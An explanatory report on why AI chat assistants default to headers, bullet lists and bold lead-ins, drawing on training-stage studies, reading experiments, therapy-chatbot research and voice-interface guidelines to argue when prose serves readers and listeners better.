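# Why AI assistants answer in headers and bullet lists where prose would serve better

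## What chat formatting is and how assistants learn it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often format an answer like a short business document. A header gives the topic, bullet points or numbered items contain the content, each item opens with a bold lead-in of a word or two and a colon, and a closing summary repeats the main point. The answer often follows a fixed template, so questions with little in common get the same sequence of sections. Writers of manuals and reference pages have long used these devices with good reason, but assistants are unusual in how readily they use them in casual chat, in letters, and in answers that needed only a sentence.

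*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes two models' answers to a question about linear graphs, which are rows of points joined in a line. One answer had sections on properties, a general definition, applications and related concepts, most of them with bullets, and a "Conclusion" describing the linear graph as a foundation for many fields. The other gave a definition, one example with its connections in a short list, and a closing note. Twenty-five raters rated the plainer answer higher for quality, at 3.92 out of 5 against 3.20, even though its definition was wrong. This is only one pair of answers, and plenty of other evidence suggests that readers prefer the more elaborate kind.

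### Markdown and rendering

A language model produces a string of characters, so it marks formatting in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary keyboard characters. A line that starts with one to six # signs is a header, a line that starts with a hyphen or an asterisk is a list item, and a phrase between double asterisks is bold. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the notation to 2004, when John Gruber published it, with Aaron Swartz's collaboration, as a tool for people who write web pages. A chat window that recognises Markdown turns the characters into visible formatting, a step called rendering.

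Suppose someone asks why basil from the supermarket always dies. The characters that leave the model might be these:

    ### Supermarket basil

    - **Problem:** A dozen or more seedlings share one pot.
    - **Fix:** Split them into three or four pots.

    **In short:** Divide the plant and it will last longer.

After rendering, the reader sees something like this:

> **Supermarket basil**
>
> - **Problem:** A dozen or more seedlings share one pot.
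> - **Fix:** Split them into three or four pots.
>
> **In short:** Divide the plant and it will last longer.

And in prose the same advice is one sentence:

> A dozen or more seedlings share that one pot, so split them into three or four and the plant will last longer.

If no program renders the Markdown, the reader sees the raw text, including the hash signs. Even when it is rendered, the model's Markdown may be faulty. *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark for Markdown output, reports broken nested lists, malformed tables and inconsistent heading levels as frequent errors.

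The rendered list would work well on a plant-care card, but the sentence would work better in a conversation. The choice should depend on the question, the reader and the screen, and the rest of this report is about why the list became the default instead.

### How an assistant gets its manner

An assistant starts as a base model, which a company trains to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Markdown is common in that collection. Freeburg points to GitHub, where programmers write nearly all their documentation in it, and to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. So a base model can produce headers and lists, but it has no settled way of answering because it only continues the text it is given.

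Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the answers. If the examples are full of bold lead-ins, the model's answers will be too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed how closely models copy the style of their training examples. A classifier could tell two base models' answers apart 96.5% of the time before both were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, but only 59.8% of the time afterward, when guessing would score 50%. When the researchers instead trained one copy of a base model on answers from Llama (Meta's model) and another copy on answers from Gemma (Google's), a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A developer who trains a model on another company's output can therefore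 pass that output's habits on to it, presumably including formatting.

Developers next collect comparisons. A person or another language model (an LLM judge) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the sort of answer that judges chose. The assistant being trained, called the policy at this stage, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy on the pairs directly. Either way, the training signal includes the judges' choices but not their reasons. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent found in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) that winning answers tended to have more bold text in votes on a French government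 website. When judges' choices follow that pattern, training can reward bold text whether or not it helped anyone.

Developers may also grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights. A judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. This tends to favor long answers that set out their points one by one.

After training, the company or developer running an assistant can still influence its formatting through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. These instructions can include a request for plain paragraphs, but they don't change the trained model, so the request has to counteract any formatting habits the model learned in training.

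Qiu and colleagues tracked two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. Many of the differences in form between the two became pronounced at the imitation stage. By the end of training, the models differed more in their use of headers, stock openings and stock sign-offs, but less in how densely they used lists. Because the study measured differences between the models rather than the amount of formatting, it identifies the stage at which conventions form but doesn't show that every later stage adds more formatting.

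Two comparisons of base models with their finished versions complicate this account. Freeburg had both versions of a small Llama model write essays on ten topics and counted 28 Markdown features from the base model and 5 from the assistant. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared four such pairs on 24 features of style and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. Mahapatra attributes the formatting to how people use the models, since they mostly ask for explanations, and headers and lists usually appear in explanatory documents. That is sensible, but the null result supports it only weakly. In three of the four pairs the finished model was further above the human rate than its base model, in one case about thirteenfold, and a test can easily miss a real effect when results vary that widely.

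The findings are consistent with each other if models learn the kinds of formatting during pretraining and post-training sets how often they use them. Post-training doesn't have to increase formatting, and in Meta's small Llama it seems to have reduced it.

### How strong the habit is

The best-known evidence that assistants have formatting habits of their own comes from the main experiment in a paper that Sun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They gave the same prompts to five 2024 chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer, using 10,000 answers per model for training and the other 1,000 for testing. Then they replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown: bold, italics, headers, numbered items, bullets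 and code blocks. They ran the same test on four smaller assistant models and their base versions.

| Models | Full text | Markdown only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 97.1% | 73.1% | 20% |
| Four smaller assistants | 96.3% | 77.7% | 25% |
| Base versions of those four | 87.3% | 38.5% | 25% |

An answer's formatting, with all the words removed, is enough to identify the model nearly three times in four. Formatting is much less useful for identifying base models, probably because they mostly write plain text. However, the base models were continuing passages from the web while the assistants were answering chat prompts, so the drop in the last row reflects the different task as well as the lack of post-training.

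An assistant can also be recognisable for using little formatting. Claude stood out in these tests partly because many of its answers had no bold text or headers, whereas ChatGPT tended to put a header on top and bold the key point of each numbered item. Features other than Markdown can also identify an assistant. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have consistent profiles of each lab's style, including the shape of its quotation marks and the spaces around its dashes.

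A newer study gives more direct evidence on whether formatting depends on the question. Qiu and colleagues gave 18 models, released between 2024 and 2026, the same 279 open-ended prompts, such as requests for jokes, gift ideas and short emails, after deleting any instructions about format. When two different models answered the same prompt, one used headers and the other did not 40% of the time. This happened only 8% of the time when one model answered the same prompt twice, and 51% of the time for two answers picked at random from any models and prompts. Two answers to the same question were therefore only somewhat more likely to agree on headers than two random answers, but much more likely to agree if they also came from the same model. For lists, the three figures were 16%, 7% and 37%, so different models agree fairly well on which questions call for a list.

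The random pairs also allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of the share of answers with headers or lists. If a share *p* of all answers has headers, two random answers will differ in whether they have them with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is highest, at 50%, when *p* is one half, so a figure of 51% (slightly over the maximum because of sampling noise) means that about half of the answers had headers. For lists, the same calculation gives either a quarter or three quarters. Three quarters is much more likely, since an answer with headers nearly always has lists too. Most of the 18 models are small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

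Comparisons with human writing give bigger numbers, but these need more careful interpretation. Mahapatra compared a thousand outputs from each of 13 models with a large sample of human-written text. The models used bullet points about 31 times as often, numbered lists 19 times as often and the phrase "in conclusion" 50 times as often. They used headers 169 times as often on average, but nearly all of that comes from one small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, which used them at roughly 2,100 times the human rate. The other twelve averaged about eight times the human rate. These ratios also somewhat overstate the difference, because a heading that a person formats in a word processor leaves no # sign to count.

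The habit varies between models, and newer models format less in some families and more in others. Freeburg asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on everyday topics, a task that clearly suits prose, and counted headers, bullets, bold phrases and numbered lists. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced about six per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 about one, and GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, none. Formatting increased in Alibaba's Qwen models. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), two older Qwen models that take images as well as text answered in plain paragraphs in over 98% of trials, while their two successors produced bullets, bold section labels and a trailing "Summary" in about 63%. Differences this large between models that do the same job suggest that developers have a good deal of control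 over formatting.

Users noticed the habit without these counts. On OpenAI's forum, Sam complains in *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses* that ChatGPT puts bullet points into letters, messages and narrative documents, sometimes after an explicit request for paragraphs, and that removing them by hand wastes time. A later reply reports the same problem in emails written by ChatGPT 5.2. Another thread, *The Battle Against Numbered Lists*, opens with a complaint broken into a numbered list with a few words per item, which reaches "In conclusion" and then adds a section of "Other considerations". These threads show how the formatting bothers some users, but they cannot show how common the problem is, because people who are content with their bullet points have little reason to post.

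When Freeburg added a plain instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown, eleven of the twelve models dropped to zero Markdown features and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, dropped to about one per thousand words. Each of those essay prompts was a single message with the instruction right beside the task. The results are compatible with a complaint in the second thread, where a user had told ChatGPT "in five ways" to write continuously and reports that the lists came back after about three messages. That user was relying on a standing instruction to hold through a whole conversation.

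## What lists do to explanations and to personal conversations

A list separates its items, which suits a packing list, where each item stands on its own. In an explanation, much of the content is in how one point relates to the next. Writers express those relationships with words such as "because", "unless" and "therefore", which they tend to leave out when they use bullets.

Suppose someone asks an assistant why there is mould on the bedroom wall. A good answer might take four steps:

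> Your new windows seal tightly, so steam from the kitchen and shower stays in the flat. It condenses on the north wall because that is the coldest surface. Mould will therefore come back after you scrub it off, unless you air the room every day. Repainting would waste money until you have that routine.

Here is the same answer as bullets:

> - **Windows:** New and tightly sealed
> - **Condensation:** Steam on the cold north wall
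> - **Mould:** Scrub the wall and air the room daily
> - **Repainting:** Not recommended for now

The list keeps all the topics but loses the connections between them. "So" made the windows the cause of the trapped steam, but in the list they are just a fact about the flat, which a reader could take for a point in its favour. "Because" explained why the mould is on that wall and not another, which also hints that warming the wall might help. "Therefore" showed that the mould returns because of the condensation, and "unless" made airing the room the condition for getting rid of it. In the list, scrubbing and airing look like equally important chores, so a busy reader may scrub but skip the airing, and have mould again in a month. "Until" tied the repainting to the airing, but the list's "for now" leaves out what the reader is waiting for.

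A more careful writer could preserve some of this in a list, since a bullet can hold a whole sentence, "because" included. The links between bullets are harder to preserve, because an item that begins with "therefore" depends on the item above it, and bullets written that way are really paragraphs. One rough test is to shuffle the items. A shopping list still works, and so does a recipe if the steps keep their original numbers, but the mould explanation no longer explains anything.

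Lorch's (1989) review of reading experiments, *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*, gives a reason to distinguish connecting words from formatting. Lorch defines a "signal" as a device that emphasises part of a text without adding to its content, such as a heading, a number or bold type. An experimenter can delete signals and still have a complete text, but deleting connectives usually leaves broken sentences, so the passage has to be rewritten. Lorch concludes that connectives belong to the content. By that definition, an assistant that uses a bold label instead of "because" is replacing content with emphasis.

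### The complaint about bullets in business

Managers complained about bullet lists long before chatbots existed. In 1998 the *Harvard Business Review* published *Strategic Stories*, an article by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley about planning at 3M. Gordon Shaw, who oversaw strategic planning there, had critiqued hundreds of plans, most of which seemed to him to be lists of good things to do. He came to suspect that the bullet format itself was part of the problem. *Strategic Stories* argues that bullets let planners stay generic, leave out how the points relate, and hide their assumptions about how the business works. It adds that a list can show the order of its items, their relative importance, or merely that they belong together, but only one of these at a time.

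Its best example is a five-year plan with three objectives: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30% and introduce ten new products a year. At least three strategies fit this list. Better marketing could increase market share, which would raise profits, which would pay for new products. New products could come first and raise both market share and profits. Or a windfall could pay for advertising and product development, which would increase market share. Managers who disagree about which strategy to follow can still approve the same list, and the article acknowledges that this is sometimes politically useful.

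Shaw and his co-authors wanted plans written as narratives, where, as one 3M manager put it, a flaw in the logic "glares right out at you". They ran no experiment, and their main example compares three short bullets with a narrative of several hundred words, so much of the narrative's extra clarity may come from its length. The example of the three strategies is more convincing, because anyone can check it by reading the objectives and trying to say which comes first.

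In 2003 Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, brought the argument to a much wider audience with *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, which applied it to slides about the space shuttle Columbia. Debris had struck the shuttle's left wing 81 seconds after liftoff in January 2003, and while the crew was in orbit Boeing engineers reported to NASA on the possible damage. Their key slide spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of hierarchy. Its title suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. The warning that the flight conditions were far outside the tests appeared only in the lowest bullets. Tufte calculated that the estimated volume of the debris was 640 times that of the test pieces. One sentence with a "but" could have put the reassurance and the warning side by side. NASA officials took the reports as reassurance and made no further attempt to assess the threat,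 and the damage to the wing destroyed the shuttle. The board that investigated the accident wrote that the headings, the arrangement and the size of the bullets had highlighted what management already believed.

In *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, Atkinson collected replies from several specialists who thought Tufte was blaming the wrong thing. Don Norman, who writes about design, said that the engineers buried the warning because they did not think it important, so the slide matched their mistaken analysis. The psychologist Richard Mayer called PowerPoint a medium that people can use well or badly, as they can books. Robert Horn, a Stanford scholar of visual communication, agreed that causal relationships are hard to show in bullets, but said this is just as true on paper. He defended subheads and recommended an informative one for every paragraph so that readers can scan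 and skip.

Norman argues well against the idea that bullets caused the disaster, and a single slide could never establish that they did. His reply does not refute the narrower claim from 3M, which Horn fully accepts.

Some arguments against bullets concern the writer more than the reader. Roberto (2013) compares the 3M article with Amazon's practice of writing six-page narrative memos, and quotes a defence of the memos that begins "Full sentences are harder to write". The difficulty is supposed to force the writer to think. In an essay on what they call a modern formatting addiction, the blogger Dynomight argues that even if ideas form a web, a reader has to meet them in some order, and writers should take responsibility for choosing a good one. A reader who commented on the essay admitted to being tempted by formatting because it is easier than working out how ideas connect. The commenter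 added that the dash at the start of a bullet hides the missing connection.

Others in the same discussion disagreed. One, who writes business proposals, finds it harder to gloss over something like the budget in separate sections than in flowing prose. Dynomight ended the essay with a heavily formatted summary, expecting it to be annoying or amusing, but was disturbed to find that it seemed "maybe good".

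The argument from effort applies poorly to AI, because a language model can write connected paragraphs about as easily as bullets. A "therefore" in its prose doesn't prove careful thinking. But prose still helps the reader, who can dispute a link between ideas only if it is on the page. "Mould grows there because the wall is cold" might be false, and a reader who knows about a leaking gutter behind that wall can object. The bullet "Condensation: Steam on the cold north wall" gives that reader much less to object to.

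### Where lists and headers help

Lists still work well for steps. Someone assembling a shelf looks away after every step and has to find their place again, which is easier in a numbered list than in a paragraph. A table comparing three phones by price, weight and battery life lets the reader read down one column. Such formatting also helps in reference text, where people look for one thing and want to skip the rest. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* recommends lists for steps, items, conditions and exceptions.

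ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, guidance from a US health agency, warns that dense "walls" of text can make people with limited literacy skip even important content. It counts any paragraph of more than three lines as a risk. This is a serious point in favour of bullets, since prose that explains how ideas connect doesn't help people who skip it. Short paragraphs solve part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

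The forum post *Do you like bullet points?* also defends using them in arguments, arguing that they expose the points a case depends on, so a critic can pick one out and refute it. That seems right for the premises, but it works less well for the steps between them, which bullets tend to omit.

Fewer people defend putting bold words at the start of each bullet. The software writer Martin Fowler observes in *Excessive Bold* that emphasis becomes less effective the more often a writer uses it. The bullet already draws the eye, and the bold words add a heading to text that hardly needs one. Fowler tries to turn such lists into prose, which he thinks flows much better.

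### What experiments on readers found

Psychologists have studied headings and numbered points for decades, and their results mostly favour formatting. From the studies available in 1989, Lorch firmly concluded that headings modestly improve memory for a text and speed up the search for specific information. Underlining, capitals and coloured type improve memory for the words they mark, but memory for everything else usually stays the same or gets worse. In two studies that used different combinations of colour, typeface and underlining to mark four or five kinds of content, readers tended to remember less of both the marked and the unmarked text. An answer that combines headers, bold lead-ins and nested bullets may have the same effect, although those studies used printed cues of a different kind.

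In *Effects of Number Signals on Reading and Recall*, Lorch and Chen (1986) had 120 college-age people read two texts with ten target sentences in each. Half saw numbers in front of those sentences. These readers read the sentences more slowly, later recalled more of them without prompting, and stayed closer to the text's order. When readers were given prompts, the numbers made no difference to recall. So the numbers seem to have helped people find the sentences in memory, and there is little sign that they knew each sentence any better.

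The benefits depend on the text. In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996), college students read passages with or without headings, overviews and summaries. These had no effect when the text had a simple structure, but in a complex text they changed which parts the students recalled and how they organised them. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* reports another pair of experiments by Lorch and Lorch, in which headings helped people recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. Short answers about everyday matters, which people often want from a chat assistant, are therefore close to the case where headings help least.

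The 1996 paper also tested what happens when only half the topics have signals. People remembered the signalled topics as well as in a fully signalled text, but they remembered the other topics worse than people who had read the text with no signals. Readers apparently paid more attention to the signalled topics and less to the others.

Studies of list layout had similar results to the work on numbers. Seki, in *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, found that people recalled a list better when its items were set apart than when they ran on continuously, and that the separated layout let them go back and reread particular points. Karreman and Loorbach (2007), in *Paragraphs or Lists?*, gave over 300 people a version of a website with either numbered lists or paragraphs. Those who got lists visited more pages and liked the site better. The researchers count the extra pages as better performance,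 though people also click around when they can't find something.

A student thesis, *Numbered lists, bulleted lists or paragraphs?*, showed 123 participants an advertising poster promoting environmentally friendly behaviour, with its arguments in one of those three forms. Participants recalled the arguments better from either kind of list than from the paragraph, but they found all three versions equally persuasive.

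People do remember listed items better, but these experiments mostly didn't test the kind of change made in the mould example. According to Lorch, researchers usually make the plain version of a text by deleting the signals and leaving the sentences alone, so both groups read the same "because" and "unless". Assistants' bullets often drop these connectives as well. The experiments also mostly measured recall, and Lorch found no studies of how headings affect comprehension. A person could remember all four bullets about the damp flat and still not know that scrubbing is pointless without airing. To test for that, an experimenter would have to compare the two versions of the answer by asking readers what happens if the tenant scrubs the wall and keeps the windows shut.

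### Casual and emotional conversations

In conversation the problem is more about register than logic. Register is linguists' term for the variety of language that belongs to a kind of situation. A doctor describing an illness would use different vocabulary, sentence lengths and layout in a referral letter than over lunch with a friend. People notice when the register is wrong, even if every word is accurate.

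Headers and numbered items belong to manuals, forms and leaflets. One of Dynomight's readers remarked that nobody uses bullets or numbered headings when talking out loud, and an assistant that speaks can't use them either. In a typed chat, they make the conversation seem like one between a patient describing symptoms and a doctor writing a prescription.

Suppose someone writes that their sister has forgotten their birthday again and that they feel silly for minding. An assistant could answer with four numbered tips, labelled "Communicate openly", "Manage expectations", "Set boundaries" and "Practise self-care". The advice might be sound, but the person hadn't asked what to do, and the tips would fit almost anyone with a sister. Shaw likewise complained that the plans at 3M were generic. A reply like "Again? I can see why that stings. Did she remember later?" is much shorter, responds to the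 detail that this has happened before, and leaves the person room to say more. A few numbered steps may still be right for someone who asks how to get through a panic attack tonight.

Researchers have mainly studied the advice rather than its layout. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models act as therapists, and compared them with human therapists in 259 motivational interviewing sessions labeled high or low quality. All four models turned to problem-solving more often than the average human therapist, by 8.5 (the smaller Llama) to 31.9 percentage points (GPT-4), and more often than even the therapists in the low-quality sessions. Therapists in high-quality sessions offered fewer solutions than those in low-quality ones and reflected the client's emotions about five turns earlier.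 However, the models reflected on clients' needs and strengths far more than the therapists in low-quality sessions did.

These models are old now, and the automatic classifier that labelled the therapists' behaviour made many mistakes, scoring 57.7% on a measure of accuracy where random labels would score 14.1%. Still, gaps as large as GPT-4's are hard to explain as noise. Chiu and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which heavily emphasizes solving the user's task.

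*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) similarly reports that models rely too much on stock phrases such as "It is understandable", while human therapists, especially in good sessions, prefer to help clients explore their negative feelings. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) asked clinicians to assess how models respond to a rupture, a breakdown in the relationship between client and therapist. The clinicians often found the right elements in the responses, including validation and next steps. Their most common concern was that the models moved from acknowledging the problem to offering solutions before engaging with the client's emotions. In one scenario, the client wanted to explain more of the background, but the chatbot kept pressing for a twice-weekly plan.

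That account is incomplete, because people don't dislike these replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models wrote some of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the others. Independent raters gave the models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for the humans. The paper also cites a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI.

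*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, also found that participants felt more heard after a model's reply (5.43 on average) than after a reply from a human expert (4.15) or a non-expert (4.39). They felt better able to cope as well, and their well-being fell after they read the experts' replies.

These results can be reconciled with the clinicians' objections. Clinicians judge a reply by its effect on a course of therapy, while Gueorguieva's raters judged single replies to posts by other people. Most of the human replies they saw also gave advice (89%, against 89% to 99% of the models' replies). Raters who preferred the AI's version of "sympathy, then advice" to a person's version might still prefer someone who just listened. The newer models in the paper's second study gave advice less often, in about 55% of replies for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% for Qwen3,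 although they were answering a different and larger set of posts.

The models' replies also followed a very predictable order. Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled each phrase by what it did, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the post or giving advice. They found one template that begins with paraphrase and validation, moves to advice and information, then alternates these with encouragement. It matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study, and 40% of the humans'. In the second study, where the human replies were top-rated Reddit comments, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and only 6% of the humans'. Only 1% to 11% of the models' replies in the first study included a question to the person. The researchers suspect that people don't notice the pattern at first but do after several conversations, which ratings of single replies would miss.

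One of the replies they print is GPT-4 Turbo's answer to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It starts with a few sentences of sympathy and concern, gives six numbered tips with bold labels, from "Set Limits" to "Professional Help", and closes with a reminder that well-being matters more than any game. Apart from the sympathy, it is laid out much like advice on a routine practical problem.

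None of these studies compared the same reply with and without its list, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. The raters may have liked such replies because of their formatting, in spite of it, or without caring either way. The claim that lists harm emotional conversations is therefore an inference, based partly on register and partly on the clinicians' objection to early solutions, which applies just as much to solutions written in paragraphs.

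Reading research adds some indirect support. Numbers draw attention to the sentences they mark, and in the experiment by Lorch and Lorch, students recalled topics without signals less well when neighbouring topics had them. In the reply about the video game, the numbered sentences are the tips and the unnumbered ones are mostly the sympathy, so a person might well remember mainly the tips. But recalling textbook-style passages as a student is very different from reading a reply in distress, so this effect needs its own test.

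Anthropic already tells Claude to avoid lists in emotional conversations, and researchers could test whether such a rule helps without much difficulty. They could take replies like the one about the game, rewrite the six tips as two paragraphs with the same advice, and ask people who had described their own troubles how heard each version made them feel. A third version could leave out the advice until the person asked for it. Comparing the three would show whether people dislike the numbered list itself or only being given advice too soon.

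## Voice and plain text, where formatting cannot be displayed

Formatting by default makes least sense in voice and plain text, because neither can display it. A reader can skim a badly chosen list, but a listener has to wait for it to end, and someone who gets it in a text message also has to read around the asterisks. Removing the symbols solves only part of the problem, especially in speech.

### How a voice assistant produces an answer

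The older kind of voice assistant chains three programs in a design called a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a text-to-speech program reads the answer aloud. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, points out that the language model in a cascade never receives or produces sound. The model does the same job as in a typed chat, so it can easily write the same headers and bullets.

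The text-to-speech program then determines what the user hears. Given the bulleted answer about supermarket basil, a program that pronounces every character would begin "hash hash hash supermarket basil, dash, asterisk asterisk problem". A program that skips symbols would produce "Supermarket basil. Problem. A dozen or more seedlings share one pot. Fix. Split them into three or four pots." That is better, but the header and bold labels are left as isolated nouns. On a screen, their size and weight show what they are for, but speech has no equivalent unless someone designs one.

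In a hybrid design, a language model takes in audio directly, without a speech recogniser, but still writes text for a separate program to read aloud, so formatting symbols can cause the same problems as in a cascade. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the written style of such models, including Markdown and bullets, to the text models inside them.

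In a speech-to-speech design, one model takes in audio and produces audio. Software converts the user's voice into a sequence of small units, the model predicts the units of a reply much as a text model predicts text, and a decoder turns them into sound. The purest version produces no written answer, so there are no formatting symbols to read aloud. Other versions generate text alongside the audio, as *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee et al., 2025) describes, and that text could still contain symbols.

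Voice assistants can speak in lists even when there is no text to format. According to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), developers can make spoken training data by running existing written conversations through text-to-speech. A model that learns from bullet points read aloud may well learn to talk the same way, announcing a topic, saying a sentence about it and moving on to the next. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a speech-to-speech model whose training data included written answers adapted for listening before they were converted to speech. The rules for adapting them call for shorter sentences, phrases such as "so" and "for example", and a little repetition where it makes the answer clearer.

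### Why listeners need a different structure

Readers can set their own pace and look back, while listeners hear the words once, in a fixed order. In a small experiment for *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), a project on describing images, eight people answered questions about images using either written or spoken information. Reading was 15 seconds faster on average and 6.38% more accurate, and listeners needed an average of 2.2 replays to catch the details. Those listeners could replay the audio themselves, but someone talking to an assistant on the phone has to ask it to repeat itself.

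Suppose someone about to leave for a fortnight asks a kitchen speaker what to do before locking up. The answer is ten items with a sentence or two on each, 200 words in all, which takes 80 seconds at 150 words a minute. The person doesn't know how long it will go on, and by the ninth item has probably forgotten the second. On a screen the same list would be a perfectly good checklist. Out loud, this would work better:

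> Turn off the water and empty the fridge, because forgetting either can leave you with a real mess. There are a few smaller jobs too. Do you want them now?

The spoken version puts the important items first, gives a reason to remember them, and lets the listener decide whether to hear more. It also helps to repeat an option's name instead of calling it "the second option", because a listener can't glance back to find it as a reader can.

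### What people prefer to hear

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it. They picked 80 questions that someone might ask aloud, had GPT-4 answer them in text, and converted the answers to speech. Three people rated each answer in each form, on scales from 0 to 2. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. Scores for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. When raters marked an answer down for length, they nearly always thought it was too long.

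In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared which of two answers people prefer when they read them and when they hear them. They took 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations, each with two answers by language models, and assigned 94 people either to read the answers or to hear them. About nine people rated each answer in each form. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, where chance would give about 50.

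Some of that disagreement is noise, since two groups of readers would also disagree about close pairs, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clearer winner. But in a separate statistical test, the switch to audio changed people's preferences on particular prompts by more than chance would explain. A company that trains a voice assistant on readers' preferences is therefore using a poor guide to what listeners want.

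Longer answers got higher ratings in both forms, although the effect was a little over a quarter weaker in audio. This seems to conflict with Cho's result, but Cho's raters judged length directly, while listeners in the newer study gave one overall score. A longer answer can earn a higher overall score for its extra content even if it feels too long.

Voice assistants still struggle with this. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 voice systems on simulated customer-service and workplace calls, and counted a call as a good experience only if the system was concise, took turns smoothly and kept the conversation moving. No system passed more than half its calls on both experience and accuracy. The combined score doesn't show how many of the failures came from long answers.

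### OpenAI's guidelines for voice

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, included a section on voice. It covered a "Standard" mode, a cascade that converted the user's speech to text for the model and the model's answer back to speech, and an "Advanced" mode, in which the model took in and produced audio itself. A system message specified which mode the model was in. In both modes the model was supposed to give concise, conversational answers, and the section paired examples of good answers with bad ones.

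In one example, a user asks what the point of the arcade game Asteroids Deluxe was, since it seems to be the same game as Asteroids. In the good answer, the assistant agrees that they are similar, mentions the shields and the smarter UFOs, and wonders whether it was "just more of a good thing". In the bad answer, the assistant starts with the developer and the release date, covers the changes to the game and its cultural impact, and then asks whether the user has a particular memory of it. The bad answer fails because it sounds like an encyclopedia entry when the user was making conversation, even though it has no bullets or headers.

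Short answers can fail too. When a user asks for the causes of the First World War in detail, the good answer is about three times as long as the bad one. The bad answer lists nationalism, militarism, imperial competition and alliances, and says they "all played significant roles", which is a bullet list written as a sentence. The good answer starts with nationalism, connects it to the race for colonies and the build-up of armies, and explains how alliances meant to deter war could also spread it. When it reaches the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, the listener can see why one murder had such large consequences. The answer ends with an offer to say more about any factor.

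When a question has many possible answers, OpenAI recommended giving a short overview and offering to say more. In its example, a user is planning a 30th birthday party. The bad answer is a list of seven items with labels such as "Venue" and "Guest List". The good one mentions a few of these in a sentence and asks whether the user wants a detailed list or wants to start with something specific.

OpenAI wrote these examples to illustrate its rules and did not publish any tests of them with listeners. They fit Cho's finding that listeners often get too much information at once. OpenAI's good examples usually begin with the answer, while the MOSS-Speech rules put the reasoning first for complex questions. That order may help the model more than the listener, because a model that has to reason out loud must finish reasoning before it can reach a conclusion.

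### Text messages, terminals and screen readers

Formatting causes fewer problems in plain text than in speech, because the reader can still skim and look back. A simple list with hyphens looks fine in a text message, and people typed such lists in emails long before chatbots. Headers and bold look worse, because the reader sees the raw symbols, as in `### Next steps` or `**Thursday**`. Tables look worst on a phone, where the rows of cells and vertical bars wrap and the columns no longer line up.

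An email displays Markdown as formatting only if the program that sends it converts the Markdown first. A web form usually keeps the characters the user pastes, so a job application may reach the employer with hash signs in it. In a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, an asterisk can also be part of a command. For example, `rm *.tmp` deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp", so a reader needs to know which asterisks belong to the command and which are formatting.

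Formatting can help blind people who use screen readers, which read a display aloud. If an app renders the Markdown properly, a header becomes a real heading that the user can jump to with a keystroke, and the screen reader can announce how many items a list has. A long answer with headings may then be easier to navigate than the same answer in unbroken paragraphs. If the app shows raw Markdown, the user loses that navigation and may hear the symbols instead. Bold lead-ins help little in either case, because screen readers commonly don't announce bold text by default.

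### What a model knows about the display

Developers use a model through an API, which lets their program send text to the model and get text back. A reply might end up on a web page, in a text message or in a database. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that an assistant used this way cannot know whether or how its output will be shown to the end user. It has to rely on the developer's instructions, or guess from the conversation.

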